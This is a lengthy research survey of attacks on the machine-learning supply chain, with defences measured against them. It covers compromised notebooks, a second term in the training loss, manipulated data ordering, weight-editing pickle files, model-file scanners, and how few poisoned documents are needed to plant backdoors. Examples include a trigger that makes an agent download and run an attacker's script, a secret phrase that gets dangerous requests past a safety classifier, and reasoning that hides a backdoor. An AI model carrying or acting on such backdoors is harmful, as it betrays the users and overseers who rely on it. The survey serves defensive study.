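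Hawkins wrote log searches to catch this. The SageMaker search flags any account that lists models, reads their details, and downloads and uploads files from one address within 24 hours. It identified the compromised account in his staged attack. He gives no false positive rate, and a data scientist making a routine model update may well produce the same sequence. He also recommends integrity checks on the stored models, which would reveal a replaced file more directly.

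### What notebook scanners can find

Static analyzers examine code without running it. Jiang and colleagues name three made for notebooks (Pynblint, NBLyzer and Julynter) and judge that these tools still lack most features of standard linters, which flag likely mistakes in code.

This kind of tool is good at finding things with a recognizable form. It can detect known malicious commands and spot text that looks like a password. It can also follow data from cell to cell and warn of leakage, where examples meant for testing end up in training and inflate the model's scores.

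Code downloaded at run time is much harder to check. The remote-control program in the April marimo attacks came from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, where the attacker had stored it as a plain file. According to Clark, none of 16 reputation services flagged the web domain, and model scanners would have missed the file because it wasn't a model. A notebook scanner checking the same download instruction would find an address on a respectable site, and the file at that address could change after the scan.

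Monitoring the running machine helps here. Sysdig reproduced the techniques marimo attackers had used to open remote command sessions, and its monitoring software detected every one. The software tracks a program's requests to the operating system, so rewording the command did not prevent detection. The result is encouraging, though Sysdig was testing its own product on techniques it had already recorded.

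Neither approach helps much when the harmful code looks like routine data preparation. Jiang and colleagues found an honest mistake of this kind in a Hugging Face notebook that prepared examples for question answering. Two wrong comparisons made the code mishandle answers that only partly overlapped the accompanying text. Both the faulty and the corrected versions are valid Python, and neither contacts a strange server or contains a password, so a scanner has no basis for flagging only the faulty one.

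An attacker could make a similar change on purpose. For the coding assistant described earlier, a cell labeled "remove duplicates" might also remove the examples that show a permission check for one bank. To catch that, a reviewer has to know what the dataset should contain and compare that with the cell's output.

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Hawkins measured how many malicious notebooks a scanner catches. A fair test would plant obvious and subtle changes in working notebooks, then report recall for each kind and the false positive rate on clean notebooks. Without these figures, a clean result shows only that the scanner found none of the patterns it checks for.

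### Isolation and its limits

If a team can't vet code reliably, it can restrict what the code can reach. The team can run each notebook on a machine that exists only for that job, supply short-lived credentials for only the data the job needs, and block unnecessary network connections.

These measures would have limited most of the attacks above. An outsider can't open a marimo terminal on a server that accepts no connections from the internet. The May 10 intruder used stored credentials to move from the notebook to the database, and could not have done so if the server had held none. Hawkins similarly advises running notebooks without administrator rights, keeping passwords out of them, and shutting down or deleting idle machines.

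A container (a package that runs a program apart from the rest of its machine) can still give an attacker a way out. On May 29, Sysdig watched another AI-driven attacker break into marimo inside a container. The container had access to the Docker socket, the channel that controls all containers on a machine, and the attacker used it to start a new container with full control of the host. Clark (2026), in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, adds that an access token in the original container opened the cluster's store of secrets, which held database passwords and cloud keys. He recommends never exposing the socket to an application and limiting what each token can read.

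Strict isolation also makes it harder for data scientists to install packages, try new datasets and return to half-finished work. Jupyter's own developers relaxed its settings under this kind of pressure, as the commits show, and Sysdig warns that research teams often set up notebook servers outside the normal security review. Short-lived machines also hinder investigators, because deleting a machine erases the kernel's memory and any logs that nobody copied elsewhere.

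Isolation protects least against a notebook that misuses the access it needs. A notebook that prepares training data must be able to write a dataset, so it can write a poisoned one even with no internet connection and no credentials beyond permission to save its result. The training job will then read that file as it normally would.

A team can reduce this risk by making each notebook save a new version of the dataset instead of overwriting the old one, and having a separate program compare the two. This works well for small edits. If a notebook was supposed to correct 40 spelling mistakes but changed 900 examples, the team can investigate. The comparison works much less well when the notebook is supposed to rewrite every example, because a few harmful changes would be mixed in with tens of thousands of expected ones.

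## Experiments in which code alone changes the model

An attacker who controls code can change a model without touching the stored dataset. Researchers have done this by altering the formula that training minimizes, by choosing the order of the training examples, and by hiding code in a model file so that loading the file changes the model.

### A second objective in the loss

Training reduces a number, the loss, that measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones. For each batch of examples, the training code computes the loss and its gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. The code then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Someone who alters the loss calculation can therefore change what the model learns.

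Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, changed only that calculation. Their version was roughly:

L = a · L(main task) + b · L(backdoor task)

The first term is the ordinary loss. To compute the second, the code copies examples from the current batch, inserts the trigger, replaces the correct answers with the attacker's, and measures how far the model's outputs are from those answers. Lowering the sum teaches the model both tasks. The altered copies exist only in memory during training, so the dataset on disk never changes.

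The attack is "blind" because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. This makes *a* and *b* hard to choose in advance, so the code sets them during training. If *b* is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model does worse on its main task. The code computes a separate gradient for each task and looks for the mix that gives the shortest combined gradient, which keeps either task from overwhelming the other. Fixed, equal values of *a* and *b* also worked in one test on handwritten digits, but they lowered accuracy on the main task by about 1.5 percentage points.

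The largest experiment used ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and 1.28 million photographs. The model's accuracy was 65.3% with or without the backdoor, but the backdoored version labeled 99% of images containing a nine-pixel pattern as "hen". In another experiment, a model that counted faces in photographs switched to recognizing four particular people when one pixel was turned off. It identified them with 62% accuracy and still counted faces about as well as before.

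In a language experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov fine-tuned a RoBERTa model with 82 million weights to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The altered code trained it to label any review that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive. The model did so 98% of the time, up from 53%, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 91.4% to 91.3%. Reviewers mention Ed Wood on their own, so the attacker wouldn't need to alter the reviews to trigger the backdoor.

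Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried three kinds of defense on the image classifier. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that pushes every image toward one answer, and SentiNet checks whether a single region of an image dominates the model's decision. Adding a third term to the loss trained the model to evade each detector and lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The third defense, gradient shaping, limits the influence of unusual examples and adds noise. It relies on poisoned examples being rare, but the altered loss affected every batch, and the backdoor still worked 99% of the time.

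They proposed checking the training process instead. The second objective requires extra passes through the model, which change the computational graph, the record of the operations that produce the loss. An expert could approve and sign the correct graph, and software could compare it with the actual one at every training step. This works if the attacker can change the loss calculation but not the comparison or the signed graph.

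The malicious code is also visible to anyone who reads the source carefully. Automated tests were little help in 2020 because those in three popular libraries checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

The smaller Olmo 3 model has about 85 times as many weights as that RoBERTa model, and nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the experiment on a large language model. The attack would probably work there, because fine-tuning a language model also minimizes a loss, and the extra term has much the same effect as mixing poisoned examples into each batch. Experiments that poison the data of larger models are therefore relevant here. An attacker who controls the code has an advantage, since the code can generate any number of poisoned examples.

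*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. Some published models come with their own Python code, which users must run to load them. In the paper's scenario, the victim controls the data, training scripts and frameworks but runs the attacker's model code, so a company's review of all its own code might not reveal the attack. Hidden logic in the model code runs during fine-tuning and lets the attacker later extract secrets from the private training data by sending the finished model ordinary queries.

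### Changing only the order of the examples

Most models learn by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch instead of after the whole dataset. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the order of the batches affects the result.

The same two batches of data can produce different models depending on their order. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0. Batch A pulls the weight toward 0, batch B pulls it toward 10, and each update covers half the remaining distance. If A comes first, the weight stays at 0 and then moves to 5. If B comes first, it moves to 5 and then back to 2.5.

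Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, express the general case this way:

θ(end) = θ(start) − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼgₖ + higher-order terms

θ stands for the weights, η for the step size, and gⱼ for the gradient of batch j at the starting weights. Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any batch order, but the second depends on the order because it includes only pairs in which batch k came before batch j. In the one-weight example, the second sum accounts for the whole difference between 5 and 2.5. Random shuffling normally keeps these effects from building up in one direction.

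The attack removes the randomness. During the first pass through the data, the attacker's code trains a small stand-in model on the same batches. It then uses the stand-in's errors to rank examples from easy to hard and arranges later passes accordingly, for example with the easiest first. The researchers either changed the order of whole batches or regrouped the examples into new batches, using each example once. They tried four orderings of each kind:

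| Task | Normal accuracy | Batches reordered | Examples regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | 90.5% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 75.6% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
| AG News (news topics) | 90.9% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

These are the best scores each attacked model reached. For the regrouped images, the best score came during the first pass through the data, before the attack started, and accuracy then fell to roughly the level of guessing. Reordering whole batches had almost no effect on the news classifier, a very small network.

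A backdoor is more worrying than a model that stops learning, because a company would notice the latter. To create a backdoor, Shumailov and colleagues computed the gradient that a batch of poisoned images would produce, then searched for clean images whose combined gradient was similar. Training on the clean images moved the weights in nearly the same direction. The attack had an average success rate of 91% with access to the model being trained, compared with more than 99% for ordinary poisoned images. Without that access, the best result was 68%. Success varied widely with the attacker's target class, and a different trigger, made of white lines, reached only 34% with access and 18% without.

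For this backdoor, the attacker needed to choose which clean examples filled certain batches, not just change their order, so some examples could repeat and others might never appear. A log of the examples used could reveal the repeats. The attack code could sit outside the training script, in the storage system or the operating system, where a reviewer of the script wouldn't see it.

There is little evidence for larger models. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) tested ordering on 60,000 training examples of digits by placing a short, carefully chosen sequence first. Accuracy fell modestly and the model kept learning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that order matters when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights. Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through training. If they all came at the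 start, later clean examples could almost erase the backdoor. But that experiment used poisoned data, so it doesn't show that the order of clean data can plant a backdoor in a language model.

There are reasons to doubt that the attack would work on language models. Shumailov and colleagues' code needs a full pass over the data to rank the examples, but a language model is trained on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. When they increased the batch size from 32 images to 128, the success rate fell from 91% to 69%, and language models train on much larger batches. On the other hand, a larger dataset gives the attacker more clean examples to choose from. Developers can guard against the attack with little effort by recording how they generated the random order and checking that training followed it.

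### Pickle files and Sleepy Pickle

Model files can also carry code. Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving objects, and a pickle file is a small program that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Most of its instructions create ordinary values, such as numbers and lists. Others import a function by name and call it, so that Python can rebuild complicated objects. An attacker can name a function that runs commands, and Python will call it when somebody loads the file. PyTorch's usual checkpoint format is an archive that contains a pickle file.

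*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle models in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second figure leaves out older repositories, so it suggests new projects are moving away from pickle while many established ones still use it.

Most attackers use pickle files to break into the computer that loads them. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) introduced Sleepy Pickle, which changes the model instead. The stored weights are clean, but when the victim loads the file, hidden code edits some of the weights in memory or replaces the functions that handle the model's inputs and outputs.

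The security company demonstrated this on GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion weights. Using a published method for editing individual facts, its researchers made the model treat drinking bleach as a cure for flu, leaving its other knowledge intact. The hidden code added less than 0.1% to the file's size and checked the computer's time zone before acting, so anyone testing the model outside the targeted time zone would have seen normal behavior. In a second demonstration, the altered model recorded users' private data and revealed it when a document contained a trigger word.

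Comparing the stored weights with the originals would not reveal the attack, because they match. A company with a trusted hash of the original file could catch it, because the altered file's hash would differ. But Trail of Bits notes that the hidden code can also sit in a separate pickle file, which need not be a model, and alter a model loaded alongside it. The model file's hash would then still match.

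If a company starts fine-tuning from a tampered file whose hidden code edits the weights on loading, the next checkpoint it saves will contain the edited weights. The backdoor then no longer needs the hidden code, and anyone who inspects the new checkpoint will find only numerical weights.

PyTorch's main protection is a restricted loader that allows only a short list of functions and has been the default since late 2024. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the loader forbids. Some libraries turn the protection off so that their models will load. The loader has also had flaws. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) reports a memory error in PyTorch that defeats the loader's restrictions.

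### What file scanners catch

Most scanners read a model file without running it and look for suspicious functions. ModelScan and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, rely largely on lists of dangerous functions, while Fickling flags anything outside a short list of safe ones. Qin and colleagues' DITTO simulates the pickle's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then uses a language model to judge whether the instructions look like normal loading. ModelShield, presented in Ali and Case's *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), instead loads and runs the model in isolation and monitors its requests to the operating system.

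The table gives recall first and the false positive rate second. Ali and Case ran the first test, and Qin and colleagues ran the second. The last column gives recall on 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face in spring 2026.

| Scanner | 84 malicious, 252 clean | 92 malicious, 959 clean | 41 found on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 89%, 6% | 92%, 5% | 29% |
| PickleScan | 94%, 6% | 100%, 29% | 56% |
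| Fickling | 2%, 100% | 99%, 99.5% | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 98%, 36% | Not tested | 93% |
| DITTO | Not tested | 100%, 0.7% | Not tested |
| ModelShield | 56%, 0% | Not tested | 100% (its own finds) |

PickleScan's recall ranges from 56% to 100% depending on the collection, so a single recall figure for a scanner means little. Even the 100% is an overestimate, because Qin and colleagues left out files that a scanner could not open. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all failed to open seven malicious files whose packaging hid the pickle. Fickling's two recall figures are hard to reconcile, but both teams found that it flagged nearly every clean file.

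The last column is biased in the other direction because it omits any malicious model that ModelShield missed. As a cross-check, Ali and Case ran the other scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models. Together, those scanners flagged 565 models, but only 8 proved malicious. ModelShield had caught 5 of the 8. A reviewer using the older scanners would have had to examine about 70 flagged models for each malicious one. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 popular model files that Hugging Face had labeled unsafe and found all of them harmless. Most were image models that used an ordinary Python function that also appears in attacks.

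DITTO has a low false positive rate because it checks how the file uses such a function. The result depends on which language model makes the judgment. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, and most of those 24 were harmless demonstrations of an attack. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it classified every file correctly.

One malicious file that ModelShield found was disguised as a Qwen2 language model. Its description implied about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes and opened a remote command session for the attacker. Users had downloaded it 108 times in three days without any of the site's scanners detecting it.

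These tests measure how well scanners find conventional malicious software. ModelShield looks for behavior such as stealing passwords, starting other programs or encrypting files. Code that only edits weights in memory doesn't have to do any of these things, so ModelShield would probably miss a Sleepy Pickle attack. A scanner that reads the file has a better chance of catching it, since it may flag the functions that let the hidden code run. Neither team reports testing files that alter the model's weights.

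### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

The safetensors format stores only weights and a short block of descriptive text. It has no instructions for calling functions, so loading the weights doesn't run code from the file. This blocks the Sleepy Pickle attack unless users load an old pickle copy, which many repositories keep beside the newer file.

Even a model stored in a safer file format, such as safetensors, can run an attacker's code if the software that loads it is flawed. In January 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described such flaws in three libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and a Swiss university. All three read a model's settings from its metadata and passed them to Hydra, a tool that builds the parts of a program named in its settings. The developers expected the settings to name only parts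 of a model, but Hydra would call any Python function named there. An attacker could therefore put code in the metadata that would run when someone loaded the model. Uni2TS and FlexTok worked only with safetensors files.

Unit 42 had alerted the developers in April 2025, and all three libraries received fixes. As of December 2025, Unit 42 knew of no attacks that used the flaws. Still, it counted more than 100 Python libraries behind models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. Hugging Face did not flag safetensors or NeMo files as potentially unsafe. Cherny reported another flaw in NeMo that let an imported model run code. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes another in how NeMo reads checkpoints, and NVIDIA has also fixed it.

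Safetensors also can't show whether the weights are sound. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that the format and the scanners deal only with code that runs when a model is loaded. Converting a tampered model to safetensors would remove the hidden code but keep every weight the code had changed.

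## Training experiments: how much poisoned data is needed

An attacker who can't reach a company's code or model files may still be able to add text to its training data. Two teams have trained models from scratch on poisoned text. They found that for at least one kind of backdoor, the amount an attacker needs shouldn't be measured as a percentage of the dataset. Researchers used to measure it that way, which made larger models look safer, because even 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus is a billion tokens, far more than most attackers could place.

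### Nonsense from 250 documents

The joint study by Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues. They trained 72 language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. The rest, all from the two smaller sizes, got half or double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each one at random positions.

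Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. If the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output by more than 50, the text was visibly garbled.

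The increase passed 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the backdoor.

The behavior, producing gibberish, was simple and fairly harmless. The researchers chose it because they could measure it in a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They also tested a second behavior, switching from English to German, by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each less effective,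 possibly because learning the behavior takes a series of separate updates.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern with a more harmful behavior. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse dangerous requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The researchers also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. They fitted a formula to those results:

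attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

In this formula, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Each added poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth and moves the success rate closer to 100%. According to the formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to keep the rate constant as n grows from 1,000 to 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

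Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the team cut the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies only to one behavior under one set of conditions.

### A backdoor that runs a command

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a dangerous behavior from pretraining through to the finished agent. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, using the open Qwen3 design, on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it from poisoned documents. The finished agents turned plain English requests into commands for a computer's terminal. The backdoor made them respond with a command that downloads and runs a script from the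 attacker's server. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

After pretraining, the team used only clean data: about 144,000 example answers, 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks. They tested two triggers with about 1,000 requests each. One was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", which an Anthropic employee might type with no attacker involved. The other was a string of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a log or a chat message.

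The agent tried each request 32 times, and the headline figures count a request as a success for the attacker if any try contained the malicious command. The table also gives the single-try rate. All figures are averages over three training runs, measured after the last stage of training.

| Model size | Ordinary string, any of 32 tries | Ordinary string, one try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
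|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting any hit in 32 tries makes sense from the attacker's perspective, because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try figure is closer to the risk in one session. For the rare string, hits were concentrated in a few requests. If every request had the same 1.8% chance per try, about 44% would have produced at least one hit in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

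Results varied a lot between training runs. At 1.7 billion weights, success with the ordinary string ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The difference between the two larger sizes is more certain, because the weakest 4-billion-weight run reached 87.9%, higher than the best run at 1.7 billion.

The wording of the poisoned documents mattered even more than the size of the model. Some stated the rule in prose, for example in a note about a software change that presented the malicious command as a routine installation step. Others demonstrated it with a made-up conversation in which a user mentioned the trigger and an assistant replied with the command. For the largest model and the ordinary string, prose gave 92.7% and conversations gave 3.2%. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

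Hu and colleagues suggest that poisoned conversations teach a way of responding, which clean conversations later overwrite. Poisoned prose may teach something more like a fact about what a situation requires, which ordinary post-training never contradicts. This makes data screening harder, because the more effective poison reads like technical documentation and has no chat formatting for a filter to find.

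Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor either. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. When the researchers removed the trigger from their test requests, the finished agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of tries.

### Half a million documents against 250

To find out how little poison would work, the team lowered the dose for the 4-billion-weight model with the rare string. They could afford only one training run at each level:

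| Share of training tokens | Poisoned documents | Success after all training, any of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The right comparison for the 1.4% is the 20.0% in the same table, since the 92.7% result came from the other trigger. The lowest dose probably beat the middle one by chance, as the counts were 14 requests and 8. Separate runs with just 250 documents produced no hits in five combinations of model size and trigger.

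The main experiment used 2,000 times as many poisoned documents as the nonsense attack, but its documents were much shorter, so it used only about 240 times as many tokens (100 million against 420,000). At the lowest dose, its 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the nonsense attack's 250 documents. Roughly the same amount of poisoned text therefore made a 13-billion-weight model produce gibberish reliably, but made a 4-billion-weight agent run the attacker's command on only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 tries at each.

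There are several likely reasons. The nonsense backdoor succeeds if the model produces any garbled text, whereas the agent must reproduce one exact web address. Souly and colleagues tested their models on plain text much like the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues' agents had to act on the rule in a chat format that the poison never used, while the user was asking for something else. The agents had also gone through three stages of clean training, which taught them to answer such requests properly.

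Nobody has tested both behaviors in the same training pipeline, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes. An earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues summarize, suggests that the behavior matters. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, backdoors that produced nonsense survived later fine-tuning and preference training, but backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

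### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is Anthropic's 2024 Sleeper Agents work, in which models normally wrote secure code but wrote vulnerable code when the prompt mentioned a particular year. Microsoft notes that a range of safety training methods failed to remove these backdoors. They were most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. But Anthropic planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so the experiment could not show whether poisoned web pages published by an outsider would have the same lasting effect.

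Hu and colleagues' results fill part of that gap. In their largest models, the attack succeeded with the ordinary string 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning, the success rate averaged only 30.2%, because the model could not carry out the attack reliably until clean training taught it the chat format used in the tests.

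Souly and colleagues got the opposite result with their German backdoor. They fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 of these examples brought the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. Continued pretraining on clean text also weakened the backdoor in Pythia, but slowly.

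The two results are compatible. Every German question with an English answer directly countered the backdoored behavior, but a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't choose training data so precisely. Safety training discourages broad categories of behavior, such as harmful answers, so it may remove a backdoor that triggers them. Hu and colleagues' clean data taught good terminal commands in general, but apparently little of it discouraged the attacker's command.

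### Poisoning after pretraining

Someone who can edit the fine-tuning data may need only a few dozen poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied the models that Anthropic uses to screen users' requests for dangerous content. They imagined an insider who wants the classifier to pass any dangerous request that contains a secret phrase. The poisoned examples were dangerous requests with that phrase added and the label changed to "harmless".

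The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model to recognize biological threats, using about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. At all three sizes, 32 poisoned examples were enough for the phrase to work nearly every time. The attack was no weaker when the poisoned share fell from about 0.4% to 0.1%.

The backdoor sometimes made classifiers easier to fool with other disguised requests, which people who attack a classifier before its release might notice. This weakness often disappeared when the training set also contained correctly labeled prompt injections, as a real training set plausibly would, and 32 poisoned examples were still enough to create the backdoor. Correctly labeled examples with near-copies of the secret phrase made the backdoor harder to learn, and the researchers then needed 256 poisoned examples.

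Bowers and colleagues also ran a smaller test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and training data from one of Anthropic's internal classifiers. With 32 poisoned examples, the phrase got 67 of 100 dangerous requests past the model, and with 128 it got all 100 past. Each result comes from a single training run. The phrase read like an instruction not to flag the request, which made it natural for the model to follow, so a meaningless phrase might need more examples. They recommend restricting who can edit a classifier's training data.

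Agents can be attacked at this stage too. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, from the team behind the web-page attack on teacher models, reports tests of three points of entry to an agent's supply chain. In the most direct, an attacker pairs a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action in the fine-tuning data, which they could do by contributing examples to an open dataset that developers trust.

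Coding agents seem to need many more poisoned examples than a classifier. *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with the warning from Minnich and colleagues, tests poisoning attacks on these agents at several poisoning rates. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion weights on about 2,400 recordings of successfully completed coding tasks, plus poisoned recordings. In the poisoned recordings, the agent read something containing the trigger, such as a file, and then deleted the user's files, leaked the user's commands or opened the machine to remote control.

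The team paired each poisoned recording with a clean copy, to teach the model that only the trigger should set off the attack. Their stated poisoning rates compare the poisoned recordings with the original 2,400, so the share of the final mix is smaller:

| Stated rate | Poisoned recordings | Share of final mix | Success in unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 240 | 8% | 0% |
| 25% | About 600 | 17% | 33–63% |
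| 50% | About 1,200 | 25% | 84–95% |

The 10% row covers only the attack that leaked commands. On tasks similar to the training data, success was already at least 86% at the 25% rate. The backdoor was harder to get working in software projects the model had not seen, which is where a real victim would use it.

The attack's success also depended on poisoned recordings in which the agent openly acknowledged the trigger in its written reasoning before acting. Without that reasoning, the success rate in unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. A developer who monitors an agent's reasoning might therefore catch this version of the attack, but other researchers have trained backdoored models whose reasoning looks innocent.

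An attacker can hardly poison such a large share of the data by slipping a few examples into someone else's dataset. The researchers assumed that the attacker does all the fine-tuning and publishes the finished model for others to download. Fine-tuning on the poisoned mix lowered the models' scores on coding benchmarks, so the researchers added a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. This restored most of the lost performance and left the backdoor intact. In the smaller model, attack success rose from 94.8% to 96.2%.

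### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which diluting poisoned data with clean data created a backdoor. They told a Qwen3-8B model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, still answered everyone in English. When the researchers added 100,000 number lists from the normal model to the training data, written for users with other names or none, the copy answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English.

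Longer training doesn't explain the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German, and training on 20 times as many, still without clean lists, produced at most 4.0%. In a dataset of fixed size, the effect was strongest when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and it disappeared when all of them were poisoned.

The researchers' explanation is that the poisoned lists leave the model with two possible causes for the German influence, the number task and the name Michael. In the poisoned data they always occur together, and the model attributes the influence to the task. The clean lists have the same task without the influence, so the name becomes the better explanation. A simple regression model expresses this as:

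L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

L is the fraction of the trait that appears when the prompt contains the trigger, nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, and n꜀ is the number of clean ones. q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poisoned task exactly. The constant a represents the model's resistance to changing its response to the task, and c represents its resistance to changing its response to the trigger. With the paper's values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and about 76% when 100,000 matching clean examples are added. The researchers chose these constants to illustrate the idea, so the close match with the experiment does not test the idea.

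The formula does fit two other findings. The German answers disappeared when the team used general instructions instead of number lists as the clean data. Even with 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor.

The effect also occurred with a more worrying trait. The training examples showed an assistant gaming its grading criteria under a system prompt that asked it to. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When the examples made up 20% of a mix with normal answers, it did so 15.7% of the time. This change is much smaller than in the German experiment, and all the language-model tests used small models and fine-tuning.

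A company could easily miss this kind of poison. If it tests a vendor's examples by fine-tuning a small model on them alone, it might find no bad behavior, and the backdoor would appear only after the company mixed the examples with similar data of its own. A more representative test would use the mix that the company plans to train on.

### Count or proportion

To separate the effects of the number and proportion of poisoned examples, researchers have to hold one fixed while changing the other. Some of these experiments did this, but in others both increased together.

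| Attack | Poisoned examples needed | What mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense, planted in pretraining | 250 documents | Count, across datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Switch to German, planted by fine-tuning | 50–90 | Mostly count, across a 100-fold range of dataset sizes |
| Secret phrase for a safety classifier | About 32 | Count, across a fourfold range |
| Terminal command, planted in pretraining | 2,500 documents for a weak effect; about 500,000 for a strong one | Not separated |
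| Malicious action by a coding agent | About 600 for partial success | Not separated |
| German answers from number lists | About 500, plus matching clean data | Both |

For the terminal command, a few extra runs by Hu and colleagues allow a rough comparison, but results varied too much between runs to settle whether the proportion of poisoned documents matters. With the rare string, 50,000 poisoned documents gave 20.8% success in a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in the 4-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion. That difference would fit an effect of proportion, but models of the smaller size averaged 4.0% when they had ten times as many poisoned documents and a higher proportion.

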